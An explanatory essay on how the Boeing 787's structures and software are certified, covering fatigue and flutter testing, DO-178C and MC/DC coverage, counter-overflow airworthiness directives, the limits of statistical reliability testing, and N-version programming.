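A structure can survive one very large load and still fail after thousands of ordinary ones. This is called fatigue, and in metal it usually appears as slowly growing cracks. Engineers test for it by using jacks and cabin pressure to put an airframe through repeated simulated flights.

Boeing (2010) announced the start of the full-scale 787 fatigue test that September. According to FlightGlobal, certification required 88,000 simulated flights, twice the aircraft's design life, but Boeing planned 165,000. The company finished the test in September 2015 and reported no fatigue in the composite airframe. Some metal parts cracked or failed early, including a bearing pad in the structure that supports the main landing gear.

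The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011, four years before the test ended. FAA rules allow this as long as no aircraft in service has made more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. Boeing stayed well within that limit. By April 2024, the most heavily used 787 had made about 16,500 flights, a tenth of the number simulated by the end of the test. The method remains standard. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a plan to simulate 120,000 flights, more than three lifetimes, on the company's newest large airliner.

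A fatigue test is evidence only about aircraft built like the one tested. Between October 2020 and August 2022, Boeing slowed 787 production and stopped nearly all deliveries while it checked whether the joins in each aircraft met its specifications, which limit the gaps between parts. Boeing says analysis found no safety problem in the aircraft already flying, but engineers were still working out whether those aircraft would need extra inspections in the long term. Boeing published this account to rebut claims that the 787 was unsafe. Even by this account, the 165,000 simulated flights did not settle whether aircraft that might differ from the test airframe would need extra inspections.

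Aircraft also get hit by hail, tools and service vehicles. An impact can separate the layers inside a composite while leaving little more than a dent on the surface. Engineers therefore assume that damage will occur and show that the structure keeps enough strength until someone finds it, an approach called damage tolerance. The FAA sorts damage to composites into five categories:

| Damage | When someone should find it | Strength that must remain |
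|---|---|---|
| Too slight to find reliably, such as a barely visible dent | Possibly never | Ultimate load, for the life of the aircraft |
| Visible dents and deep scratches | At a scheduled inspection | More than limit load |
| Large, obvious damage | Within a few flights, by staff with no special training in composites | Limit load, or close to it |
| Damage from a known event, such as a bird strike or burst tyre | After the flight on which it happens | Enough to finish that flight with gentler manoeuvres |
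| Severe damage from an event outside the design criteria, such as a serious collision with a vehicle | When staff report the event | No set level |

Damage can be dangerous even if it does not grow. A small crack in metal may barely weaken a part until late in the crack's growth, but a heavy blow to a composite part weakens it at once, and the part stays weak until someone repairs it. The FAA warns against leaving such damage in place for long, even if repeated loading does not make it worse.

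### What composites changed

Before the 787, the FAA had no crash standard for a whole airliner, because accidents involving existing fleets had not shown a need for one. A composite fuselage might break instead of crumpling and absorbing energy as a metal one would.

The special condition on crashworthiness covered a range of vertical speeds, up to about the speed an object reaches when dropped from 14 feet (4.3 metres). According to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, heavy items had to stay in place, the forces on occupants had to remain acceptable, and people needed enough space to survive and a clear way out. Meeting these criteria only at the highest speed would not have been enough, because a structure that cushions occupants by crushing in a hard impact may be too stiff to do so in a milder one.

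The wings hold the fuel, and nobody knew how well the new tank structure would resist pieces of a burst tyre. The FAA required Boeing to consider penetration and secondary effects, such as a pressure wave travelling through the fuel. Tests also showed that the composite fuselage skin and the structure around it could keep the cabin survivable for five minutes in a fire after a crash.

Lightning was harder to deal with. Carbon-fibre composite conducts electricity less well than aluminium, so a strike is more likely to cause sparks at fasteners and joints. Ideally, each tank would remain safe if one layer of protection failed, but the FAA accepted that this was impractical in some places. Boeing could count the protection from a system that fills the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen-rich gas, which makes the fuel vapour much less likely to burn. It then had to show that the remaining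 weak points were extremely unlikely to ignite the vapour. Engineers can test whether a particular fastener sparks, but they have to estimate the overall probability through a safety assessment.

### Testing systems on the ground and in flight

Suppliers test each piece of equipment before installation. They usually follow DO-160, an industry standard that covers conditions such as heat, cold, vibration, humidity, low air pressure and electrical interference. These tests are useful only if they reproduce the conditions in which the equipment will operate. The Boeing 787–8 Critical Systems Review Team found that companies had sometimes used a familiar component in a new way on the 787 and assumed that its earlier record still applied. The weaknesses then appeared in service.

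In integration laboratories, engineers connect real computers, actuators and wiring to a simulation of the rest of the aircraft. They can look for faults that appear only when systems work together, and deliberately cause failures that would be too dangerous to try in flight. Boeing then ran what it called gauntlet tests on the first complete 787, operating the aircraft's systems on the ground. The last round took two days because engineers only had to recheck what they had improved since the previous round.

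Six aircraft took part in the flight tests, and MIT Technology Review reported a plan for more than 3,000 hours of flying. Test pilots begin at moderate speeds and altitudes and work towards the edges of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Engineers compare the results with their predictions before clearing the next step.

Engineers are especially careful with flutter, a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a bending or twisting wing or tail. Normally the vibration dies away, but above a certain speed it can grow until the structure breaks. Engineers first shake the aircraft on the ground to measure its natural frequencies. In flight, they disturb the structure at increasing speeds and measure how quickly the vibration fades. Section 25.629 of the regulations requires flight tests up to the highest speed that pilots demonstrate in a dive.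 It also requires analysis showing that there will be no flutter up to 15% beyond the design dive speed. Engineers rely on the model for that extra margin because the flight tests don't cover it.

Flutter depends on mass as well as stiffness, so small changes can matter. For composites, the FAA tells engineers to consider water that has seeped into a damaged panel, the weight of a repair and extra coats of paint. They also have to consider failures of the flight controls. On the 787, Boeing identified hidden failures that could leave the aircraft one further failure from catastrophe. It also documented that, after any single control failure other than a jam, the combined probability of further failures that could prevent a safe landing was below 1 in 1,000.

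The most serious event of the 787 flight tests was an unplanned electrical fire. On 9 November 2010, fire broke out in a power panel in the aft electronics bay as the second test aircraft approached Laredo, Texas. The aircraft lost its primary electrical power, but backup systems took over and the crew landed safely. The backups included a ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow to generate emergency power. Boeing traced the fire to a short circuit or electrical arc, probably caused by loose debris. It changed the power panels and updated the software that manages and protects the electrical supply. Test flights resumed on 23 December.

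The landing supported the prediction that the 787 could survive a major electrical failure, but Boeing's changes suggest that it was not satisfied with how the system contained the fault. Flight tests can also reveal much smaller problems. During certification of the longer 787-9, a capacitor in the ram air turbine's control unit failed in flight. Boeing also found that pilots pressing a knob could accidentally turn it and change the autopilot's selected altitude without noticing.

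### Why engineers can trust the gaps between tests

Engineers can usually predict what a structure will do between two tested loads because they know the physics. Up to limit load, most of an airframe responds almost in proportion to the force on it, and the effects of separate forces add together. If P₁ is a bending load, P₂ is a twisting load and ε is the strain at some point, then

ε(aP₁ + bP₂) = aε(P₁) + bε(P₂)

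for any amounts *a* and *b* within that range. Two measurements can therefore cover an unlimited number of combinations. The rule is only approximate for a wing that bends as far as the 787's, and the regulations require engineers to allow for the way large deflections redistribute the load.

Safety margins protect against moderate errors. Suppose engineers design a part to fail exactly at ultimate load, but the real stress is 10% higher than they calculated. If stress rises in proportion to load, the part would fail at 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36, times limit load. It would not meet the regulation, but it would still be stronger than service should ever require.

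This reasoning is much weaker near a sudden change in behaviour. A thin strut under compression stays almost straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bows sideways and may collapse. For an ideal strut with hinged ends, that value is

P = π²EI ÷ L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. Measurements at 80% and 90% of the critical load may look reassuringly similar, and simply extending the trend would miss the collapse. Engineers have to calculate the critical load separately, and small imperfections can lower it.

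AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* describes a test of Boeing's 777X, the family that includes the 777-9, in which the aluminium skin under the fuselage buckled and ruptured at 1.48 times limit load. The failure was violent, but it came at 99% of ultimate load, so the engineers had overestimated the structure's strength only slightly. Flutter can be just as abrupt, because a vibration that fades quickly at one speed may grow at a slightly higher one.

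The prediction for the 787's wing join was a worse failure, because the model misrepresented how the load passed through the join. Calculating more points between the tests would have repeated the same mistake. Engineers guard against this by testing complete structures at loads beyond those they expect in service, where an effect they have overlooked is more likely to appear. They have no comparable basis for predicting how software will behave between tests, because a tiny change in the input can lead to a completely different result.

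## How software and electronics are assured without a failure rate

A program contains the same instructions after ten years of flying as it did when it was installed, so any mistake in it has been there from the start. The mistake causes a failure only when a particular combination of inputs and timing occurs, which could be on the first flight or never.

A tiny mistake in software or electronics can also have an enormous effect, whereas a single broken fibre in a composite wing would make no measurable difference. Computers often store a whole number as 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, with the top bit showing whether the number is negative. If that one bit is wrong, an altitude of 1,000 feet becomes roughly minus two billion feet.

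*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the usual statistical methods of quality control work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. Regulators therefore rely on development assurance for software.

### From requirements to tested code

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA approved it in December 2011, four months after the FAA certified the 787, so the aircraft's original software came under the previous edition, DO-178B, from 1992. The two editions have the same structure and much of the same text. Both list objectives, and developers choose how to meet them. The FAA will also consider ways of showing compliance other than DO-178.

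The following example is invented. Suppose that a program controls the spoilers, panels on top of the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The developers write plans for developing, checking and controlling the software, and agree with the authority how these will meet the objectives.
2. They write high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. The spoilers must extend if the pilots have armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight.
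3. They turn these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to work from without further information. These specify how often to read each sensor, what wheel speed counts as spinning, and what to do if a signal disappears.
4. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft.
5. Reviewers compare the results of each step with those of the step before. They look for requirements that are vague, contradictory or impossible to test, as well as for mistakes in the code.
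6. Testers write tests from the requirements and run them on the executable code. A test written from the code could simply repeat the programmer's misunderstanding.

The tests have to include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres the pilots had not commanded, because a software error let one of its units use data from a failed accelerometer. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the testers had not considered every possible input condition.

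Traceability connects all these steps. Developers record which low-level requirements implement each high-level one, which lines of code implement those, and which tests check them. They can then follow the links down to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

Some low-level requirements come from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement. For example, the designers of the spoiler software have to choose how the program keeps track of time, because the requirements for the spoilers don't specify a method. The standard calls these derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the safety engineers, who check whether they create a new hazard.

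For some objectives, the standard requires independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work cannot be the person who produced it. Developers must also keep every document, program and test under configuration control. They identify each version, record why it changed, and make sure they can reproduce the exact program they tested. Otherwise the evidence might apply to a different version from the one on the aircraft. The authority, or company employees acting for it, reviews the project at several stages.

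The assurance level from the safety assessment determines how many objectives apply. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the DO-178B totals, which are close to the current ones:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 65 |
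| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only two objectives in DO-178C apply to Level A alone. One requires developers to check any executable code they cannot trace to the source code, such as instructions the compiler added. The other sets the strictest standard for how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program.

### Finding code that no requirement explains

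In structural coverage analysis, engineers record which parts of the code run during the requirement-based tests. If some code never runs, they have to find out why. The testers may have missed a case, or the programmer may have added something that the requirements leave out. The code may also be dead, meaning that nothing can ever reach it, or it may belong to an option that this aircraft does not use. Writing a test just to make the code run would hide the problem.

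At Level C, the tests must exercise every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision can contain several conditions, each true or false, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

The spoiler program's decision is "A and (B or C)". With three conditions there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

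| Test | A: pilots have armed the spoilers | B: wheels are spinning | C: gear is carrying weight | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, according to LDRA's *MC/DC*, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. Six conditions therefore need at least 7 tests instead of 64, and twenty need at least 21 instead of more than a million.

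Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports that many developers surveyed said the requirement was difficult and far too expensive to meet. Rushby's analysis suggests that regulators might still want it because, besides making the tests thorough, it forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach. Tests based on vague requirements would leave many branches of the code unexercised. The standard does not explain the purpose of most of its objectives, so a developer who proposed another method might match the thoroughness but lose the other two benefits without noticing.

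Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly written "B or C, but not both". All four tests would still pass and achieve full MC/DC on the mistaken code, so the coverage figure would not reveal the error. But the spoilers would stay down whenever the wheels were spinning and the gear was carrying weight, as happens on a normal landing. Any sensible tester working from the requirements would test a normal landing and probably find the mistake.

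Coverage also cannot detect code that the programmer forgot to write or a requirement that was wrong. It shows little about faults that depend on how long a program has been running. It is even less useful for a neural network, which may perform the same sequence of calculations for every input.

### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

The safety assessment allows a hazardous failure condition to be a hundred times as likely as a catastrophic one. Yet Level A software has to meet only two more objectives than Level B, although twelve more of its objectives require independence. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the safety assessment limits how often something fails, while the objectives concern whether the program is correct.

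One answer came from Bev Littlewood, a researcher in software reliability, and others. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, describes the idea as "possibly perfect" software. If a program contains no dangerous mistakes, it will never fail dangerously. The risk is therefore:

probability of failure = probability that the program is flawed × probability that a flawed program fails

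Suppose a program has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed one would fail once in a million hours. The expected failure rate is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. More checking makes a flaw less likely, so it reduces the risk even if nobody observes a failure.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is hard to justify, because nobody has a reliable way to derive such a number from a list of completed objectives. The average is also less reassuring than it looks, because every aircraft of a type may carry the same program. If that program contains the flaw, every aircraft in the fleet faces a risk of one in a million per hour.

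The best evidence for the approach is the accident record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although there had been less serious accidents and incidents. The two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, complicate that record. Rushby also credits experienced companies, a strong safety culture and an industry that changes slowly, so it is hard to know how much of the success is due to the standard.

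### Chips, tools and proofs

Some functions run on custom chips instead of in software. Engineers design these chips in languages that resemble programming languages, and can make similar mistakes. The standard for this work is DO-254. If a device is simple enough, engineers can check its behaviour under all foreseeable conditions. Otherwise they need a controlled process with requirements, reviews, tests and traceability, much as they do for software. Unlike a program, a chip can also break physically. Engineers put the rate of physical failures into the fault tree, but handle design mistakes through development assurance.

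A faulty software tool used by developers could insert an error into an aircraft program or fail to report one. Engineers must therefore either check everything the tool produces or qualify it, which means providing evidence that it works, under a companion standard, DO-330. The requirements are strictest when a tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software. In *A Reverse Engineer’s Perspective on the Boeing 787 ‘51 days’ Airworthiness Directive* (2020), the security company IOActive reports that a tool developed to Level A of DO-178B generates configuration files for the 787's data network. Developers do not usually qualify compilers, because they test the executable code that compilers produce.

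Another supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Formally comparing the spoiler requirement with the mistaken code would reveal the mismatch, because the two give different answers when all three conditions are true. Developers can count such proofs as evidence, but DO-333 treats them as a complement to testing. A proof relies on assumptions about the processor and the environment, and it can show only that the program meets the requirement as written.

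### The 787's shared computers

The common core contains two cabinets, each with eight processing modules that have the same hardware and basic operating system. It also has 21 units that connect sensors, valves and older equipment to the network.

IOActive uses the landing gear to show how these parts work together. When a pilot moves the gear lever, one of the 21 units converts the signal into a network message. A program in a processing module reads the message and the positions of the gear and its doors, then sends commands back over the network. Another unit may then energise the valves that move the gear.

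A module can run a Level A program beside a Level E one, for which the standard has no objectives. If the Level E program could overwrite the Level A program's data or take up all the processor's time, developers would have to treat both as Level A. The 787's operating system prevents such interference through partitioning that follows the ARINC 653 standard.

Each program has its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each program also has fixed time slots in a repeating schedule. When a slot ends, the operating system moves on to the next slot even if the program has not finished, so a program stuck in an endless loop wastes only its own time. The network similarly enforces a minimum gap between messages on each channel. For example, a gap of 8 milliseconds would limit a channel to 125 messages per second, so a faulty program could not flood the network.

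RTCA's guidance for shared computers, DO-297, divides responsibility among the supplier of the computers, the developers of each program and the integrator, the company that combines them. The authority can accept the computers and the programs separately, and the integrator then shows that they work together. If partitioning is sound, developers can change one program without retesting all the others from the beginning.

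Partitioning does not stop a program from sending a wrong value to another program that is meant to receive its data. It also does not protect against faults in the shared parts. Every module runs the same operating system, so a design mistake in it could affect all sixteen.

### The counter that ran out after 248 days

Each of the 787's four main generators has a control unit, which regulates the generator and takes it offline if something goes wrong. In 2015 Boeing told the FAA about a fault it had found in laboratory tests. A software counter inside each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a fail-safe mode. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would all enter this mode at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

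The FAA did not publish the size of the counter or what it counted. But 248 days is almost exactly how long a signed 32-bit counter lasts if it counts hundredths of a second:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days

Such a counter can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding one to that number gives −2,147,483,648, so a clock based on the counter would jump back by about 497 days.

The FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition (Federal Register, 2015). It required airlines to switch off each 787's electrical power at least every 120 days, which reset the counter. The order took effect on 1 May without the usual public comment period, and aircraft already overdue had seven days to comply. The FAA estimated that each shutdown would take one hour of work and cost $85. If an airline missed one shutdown, the next would still come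 at 240 days, before the counter overflowed.

In December 2015, Boeing issued instructions for installing corrected software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made installation compulsory almost three years later. From 20 November 2018, airlines had twelve months to update all six generator control units on each affected aircraft, and had to keep switching off the power until they did. They also had to update other software to matching versions, including the fuel quantity program on some aircraft. Configuration control therefore has to cover combinations of programs.

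### Faults after 51 days and 22 days

In March 2020 the FAA ordered airlines to switch 787s off and on again for a different reason. Each message on the aircraft's network carries the time it was sent, so that receiving equipment can reject old data. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the function that checks for old data could stop working after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, both pilots might see an out-of-date altitude or airspeed that appeared current. If the airspeed was out of date, they might also lose the warning that the aircraft was about to stall or was flying too fast. The loss of this check is a latent failure, and switching the power off limits how long it can stay hidden.

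The FAA did not state the cause, which may differ from that of the generator fault. IOActive suggests that a timestamp in the network messages overflows. The article bases this theory on a nearby data connection that runs at 33 million cycles per second. At that rate, the timestamp's 47 usable bits would run out after 49.4 days, more than a day and a half before the limit. If the timestamp advanced 32 million times per second instead, it would run out after 50.9 days. The author acknowledges that the theory could easily be wrong.

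The number of days is not a very reliable clue, because the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) gives the limit as "51 days (1,000 hours)", and 51 days is 1,224 hours. The notification covered 961 aircraft worldwide and reported that Boeing and the FAA were working on a permanent solution. Australia's regulator, CASA, still lists the order among the 787 directives in its *Airworthiness Directives*, which is weak evidence that the order remains in force.

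A third fault affected the flight controls. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), airlines had to switch off either the aircraft or its three flight control modules at regular intervals, because all three might reset together after 22 days of continuous power, which could briefly stop the control surfaces from responding to the pilots. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), published in October, required new software to correct this. The update also dealt with sudden false drops in the displayed airspeed in certain weather, which could lead pilots to overload the structure with their control inputs.

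### Why the checks and backups did not help

Under DO-178B, reviewers were already supposed to look for arithmetic overflow, so the generator fault does not point to a missing check in the standard. The directives do not explain how the fault got through. Reviewers may have missed it, or the designers may have assumed that airlines would switch the aircraft off long before 248 days. In the second case, the designers should have recorded the assumption and made sure that a maintenance rule supported it. In 2020 the FAA noted that no existing rule required airlines to switch off a 787 even once every 51 days.

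Coverage analysis would not have revealed the overflow. If the counter advanced every hundredth of a second, the instruction that increased it would have run almost as soon as a test began, and the analysis would have counted it as covered, even though a test of ordinary length would never have reached the overflow. Testers could have started the counter close to its maximum, but they would have needed a reason to try it, which a requirement stating the longest period of continuous power could have given them.

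Having four control units did not help either, because they had the same flaw and could start counting at the same moment. If they did, all four would fail together unless someone switched them off within 248 days. The fail-safe mode made sense for a single faulty unit, since the other three generators could keep running, but it was dangerous when every unit entered it at once.

The 787 had emergency power, and its special condition required it to fly and land safely without its normal generators, but the FAA still concluded that losing all alternating-current power could lead to a loss of control. Once Boeing had found the overflow, engineers knew exactly when it would happen and could prevent it with a scheduled shutdown.

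## Why testing alone cannot show the required safety

The most direct way to find out how often something fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This works for pumps and bearings, but the limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, is far too low to verify this way.

### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which is tiny if the rate is high and the run is long. A long run without a failure therefore makes a high rate implausible. At confidence C, engineers can rule out any rate above

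−ln(1 − C) ÷ t

If a system runs without failing, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the number of hours it ran. Showing that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure. If the system fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Boeing had delivered 1,322 of its 787s by October 2026. If each one flies 4,500 hours a year, the fleet would need about 500 years to log three billion hours. The roughly 3,000 hours planned for the 787's flight tests could show only that a failure was rarer than about once in 1,000 hours. Even the 482 million hours flown by all 737s would give an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and only if every aircraft had carried the same system and it had never failed.

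The formula also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service. If airlines had switched off every 787 once a week, the fleet could have flown three billion hours without reaching the counter overflow that occurs after 248 days of continuous power.

Probability applies to design failures as well as hardware failures, because nobody knows in advance which flight will trigger a design fault. Engineers often call hardware failures random and design failures systematic, which suggests that probability applies only to hardware. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* rejects this distinction as misleading.

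### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started with a system that has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every input, and they note that the problem would be harder if it were not.

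One shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the improvement and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. A program that reads its inputs ten times a second would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, reaching that level would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if we generously assume that the trend continues that far.

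*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testing alone can rule that out only through another long run.

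Computers are now fast enough to change part of this argument. If 10,000 computers each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would cover three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, warn that it then matters more whether the simulated conditions match real ones and whether the method for checking each answer is right. A simulator will not produce a hazard its developers never thought of, however many hours it runs.

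The 1993 paper also asks what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%. To be 95% sure that the next 1,000 hours will be failure-free, an observer would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure.

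"No opinion" is hard to define mathematically, and the paper describes its own version as unrealistic. It therefore also works backwards, from the confidence someone wants after a test to the confidence they would need before it. In one example, to believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, a person would have needed to put the chance at 46% before the test began. The test added only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from somewhere else.

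### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers avoid such long tests for hardware by multiplying the failure rates of independent backups. They try to do the same for software with N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on.

Taking the majority answer of several programs could make failures far rarer. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours. If they do not, it could be wrong as often as once in 100 hours.

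Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students wrote 27 versions, and each had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it.

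The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. They estimated that this many inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Versions from both universities shared failures, so a common teacher does not explain the result.

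Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification caused any of the shared mistakes.

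Supporters of the method objected that the students had worked too casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, where failure rates were available. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. That study used a development method closer to the one the critics favoured, and it also found that failures were not independent.

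Extra versions did reduce failures in the experiment. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a group of three on about 4 in 100,000, roughly 18 times better. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been around one in a million. These figures may not carry over to an aircraft, because the programs were no longer than about 1,000 lines and most of the students had little professional experience. Engineers would still need evidence before assuming that versions fail independently.

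That evidence is as hard to get as the original proof. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. With independent failures, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

Voting and cross-checking can introduce new problems. *Design for Validation* describes an experimental F-16 fighter with three flight control channels. The channels ran without a shared clock because the designers feared that synchronised channels would be more vulnerable to lightning and electrical interference. Most of the anomalies in its flight tests came from mistakes in combining separately developed systems, and many involved unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the logic that managed them.

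Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again producing many programs from one specification. The extra programs improve reliability only to the extent that they contain different mistakes.

### How understanding makes a few tests go further

The central argument for predictability is that if testing, debugging and voting cannot give engineers the confidence they need, most of it has to come from knowing how the system works.

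Suppose a program must stop the flaps from extending above 200 knots, and it receives the airspeed in steps of a tenth of a knot from 0 to 500, which gives 5,001 possible inputs. A tester who knows nothing about the program tries 50 of them at random, and the program answers all 50 correctly. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the program gets fewer than about 6% of the inputs wrong.

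Now suppose reviewers have read the code and established that it only compares the airspeed with one stored number. It can still be wrong, but only in a few ways. The number might be incorrect, the comparison might be backwards, or the program might mishandle exactly 200 knots. Tests at 199.9, 200.0 and 200.1 knots would reveal any of these mistakes, so three tests are enough for all 5,001 inputs.

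The tester needed a specification to choose those three inputs and to know the right answers. The reviewers also had to show that the design could go wrong only in those few ways. With a specification and that analysis, engineers need tests only to check the reasoning, which takes far fewer tests than estimating a failure rate. They used the same approach with the 787's wing, taking measurements at a limited number of loads to check a model that covered all the others.

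One wrong answer in 5,000 is a low failure rate in a purely statistical trial, but for engineers who rely on their understanding of the design, it is a serious problem until they can explain it, because whatever they have misunderstood could also affect inputs they have not tried. They have to find the cause, correct it and check what else it could affect.

If the reviewers had missed a second condition, such as a timer that switches the check off after an hour, the three tests would still have passed, but the conclusion would have been wrong. Software is particularly vulnerable to such an oversight because it usually has no equivalent of the safety margins that protect a mechanical part, as Littlewood and Strigini point out.

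The specification may also be wrong. In a NASA presentation, *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*, Graydon (2023) observes that in accidents the software has usually done what its specification required. When the specification was wrong, the mistake was often in how it required the software to handle faults. In 2020, for example, rudder oscillations at touchdown caused all three flight computers on an Airbus A330 to fail.

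### Extending the claim step by step

Researchers at City University London and John Rushby of SRI International have turned this argument into a calculation. It builds on Littlewood's idea of "possibly perfect" software. If *p* is the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and *q* is the chance that a faulty program fails in any one hour, then the probability of getting through *n* hours without a failure is

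p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the hours add up, but the first stays the same. If engineers can justify a *p* of 90%, the chance that the fleet completes its whole lifetime without a dangerous failure is at least 90%, however long that lifetime is. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that this would satisfy the regulatory requirement by itself, because such a failure would not be expected in the life of the fleet.

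There would still be a 10% chance that the software was faulty, perhaps badly. Rushby notes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that among ten aircraft types approved this way, one could be expected to have faults. Engineers therefore also need some assurance that a faulty program would not fail often, which they can get from flight tests and early service.

The difficulty is that nobody knows *q*. Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by assuming whatever value gives the worst prediction, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. After *r* hours without a failure, the chance of another *n* is

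[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r + n)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The worst value of *q* is in the middle, because a program that failed very often would already have done so, and one that hardly ever failed would do little harm. For example, if *p* is 90% and the program has run for 3,000 hours without failure, the worst value of *q* for the next 3,000 hours is about one failure in 4,200 hours. Even with that value, the chance of no failure is 97.4%. Over the next 30,000 hours, the chance of no failure is at least 92.7%. If *p* were only 50%, the chance for the next 3,000 hours would be at least 83%.

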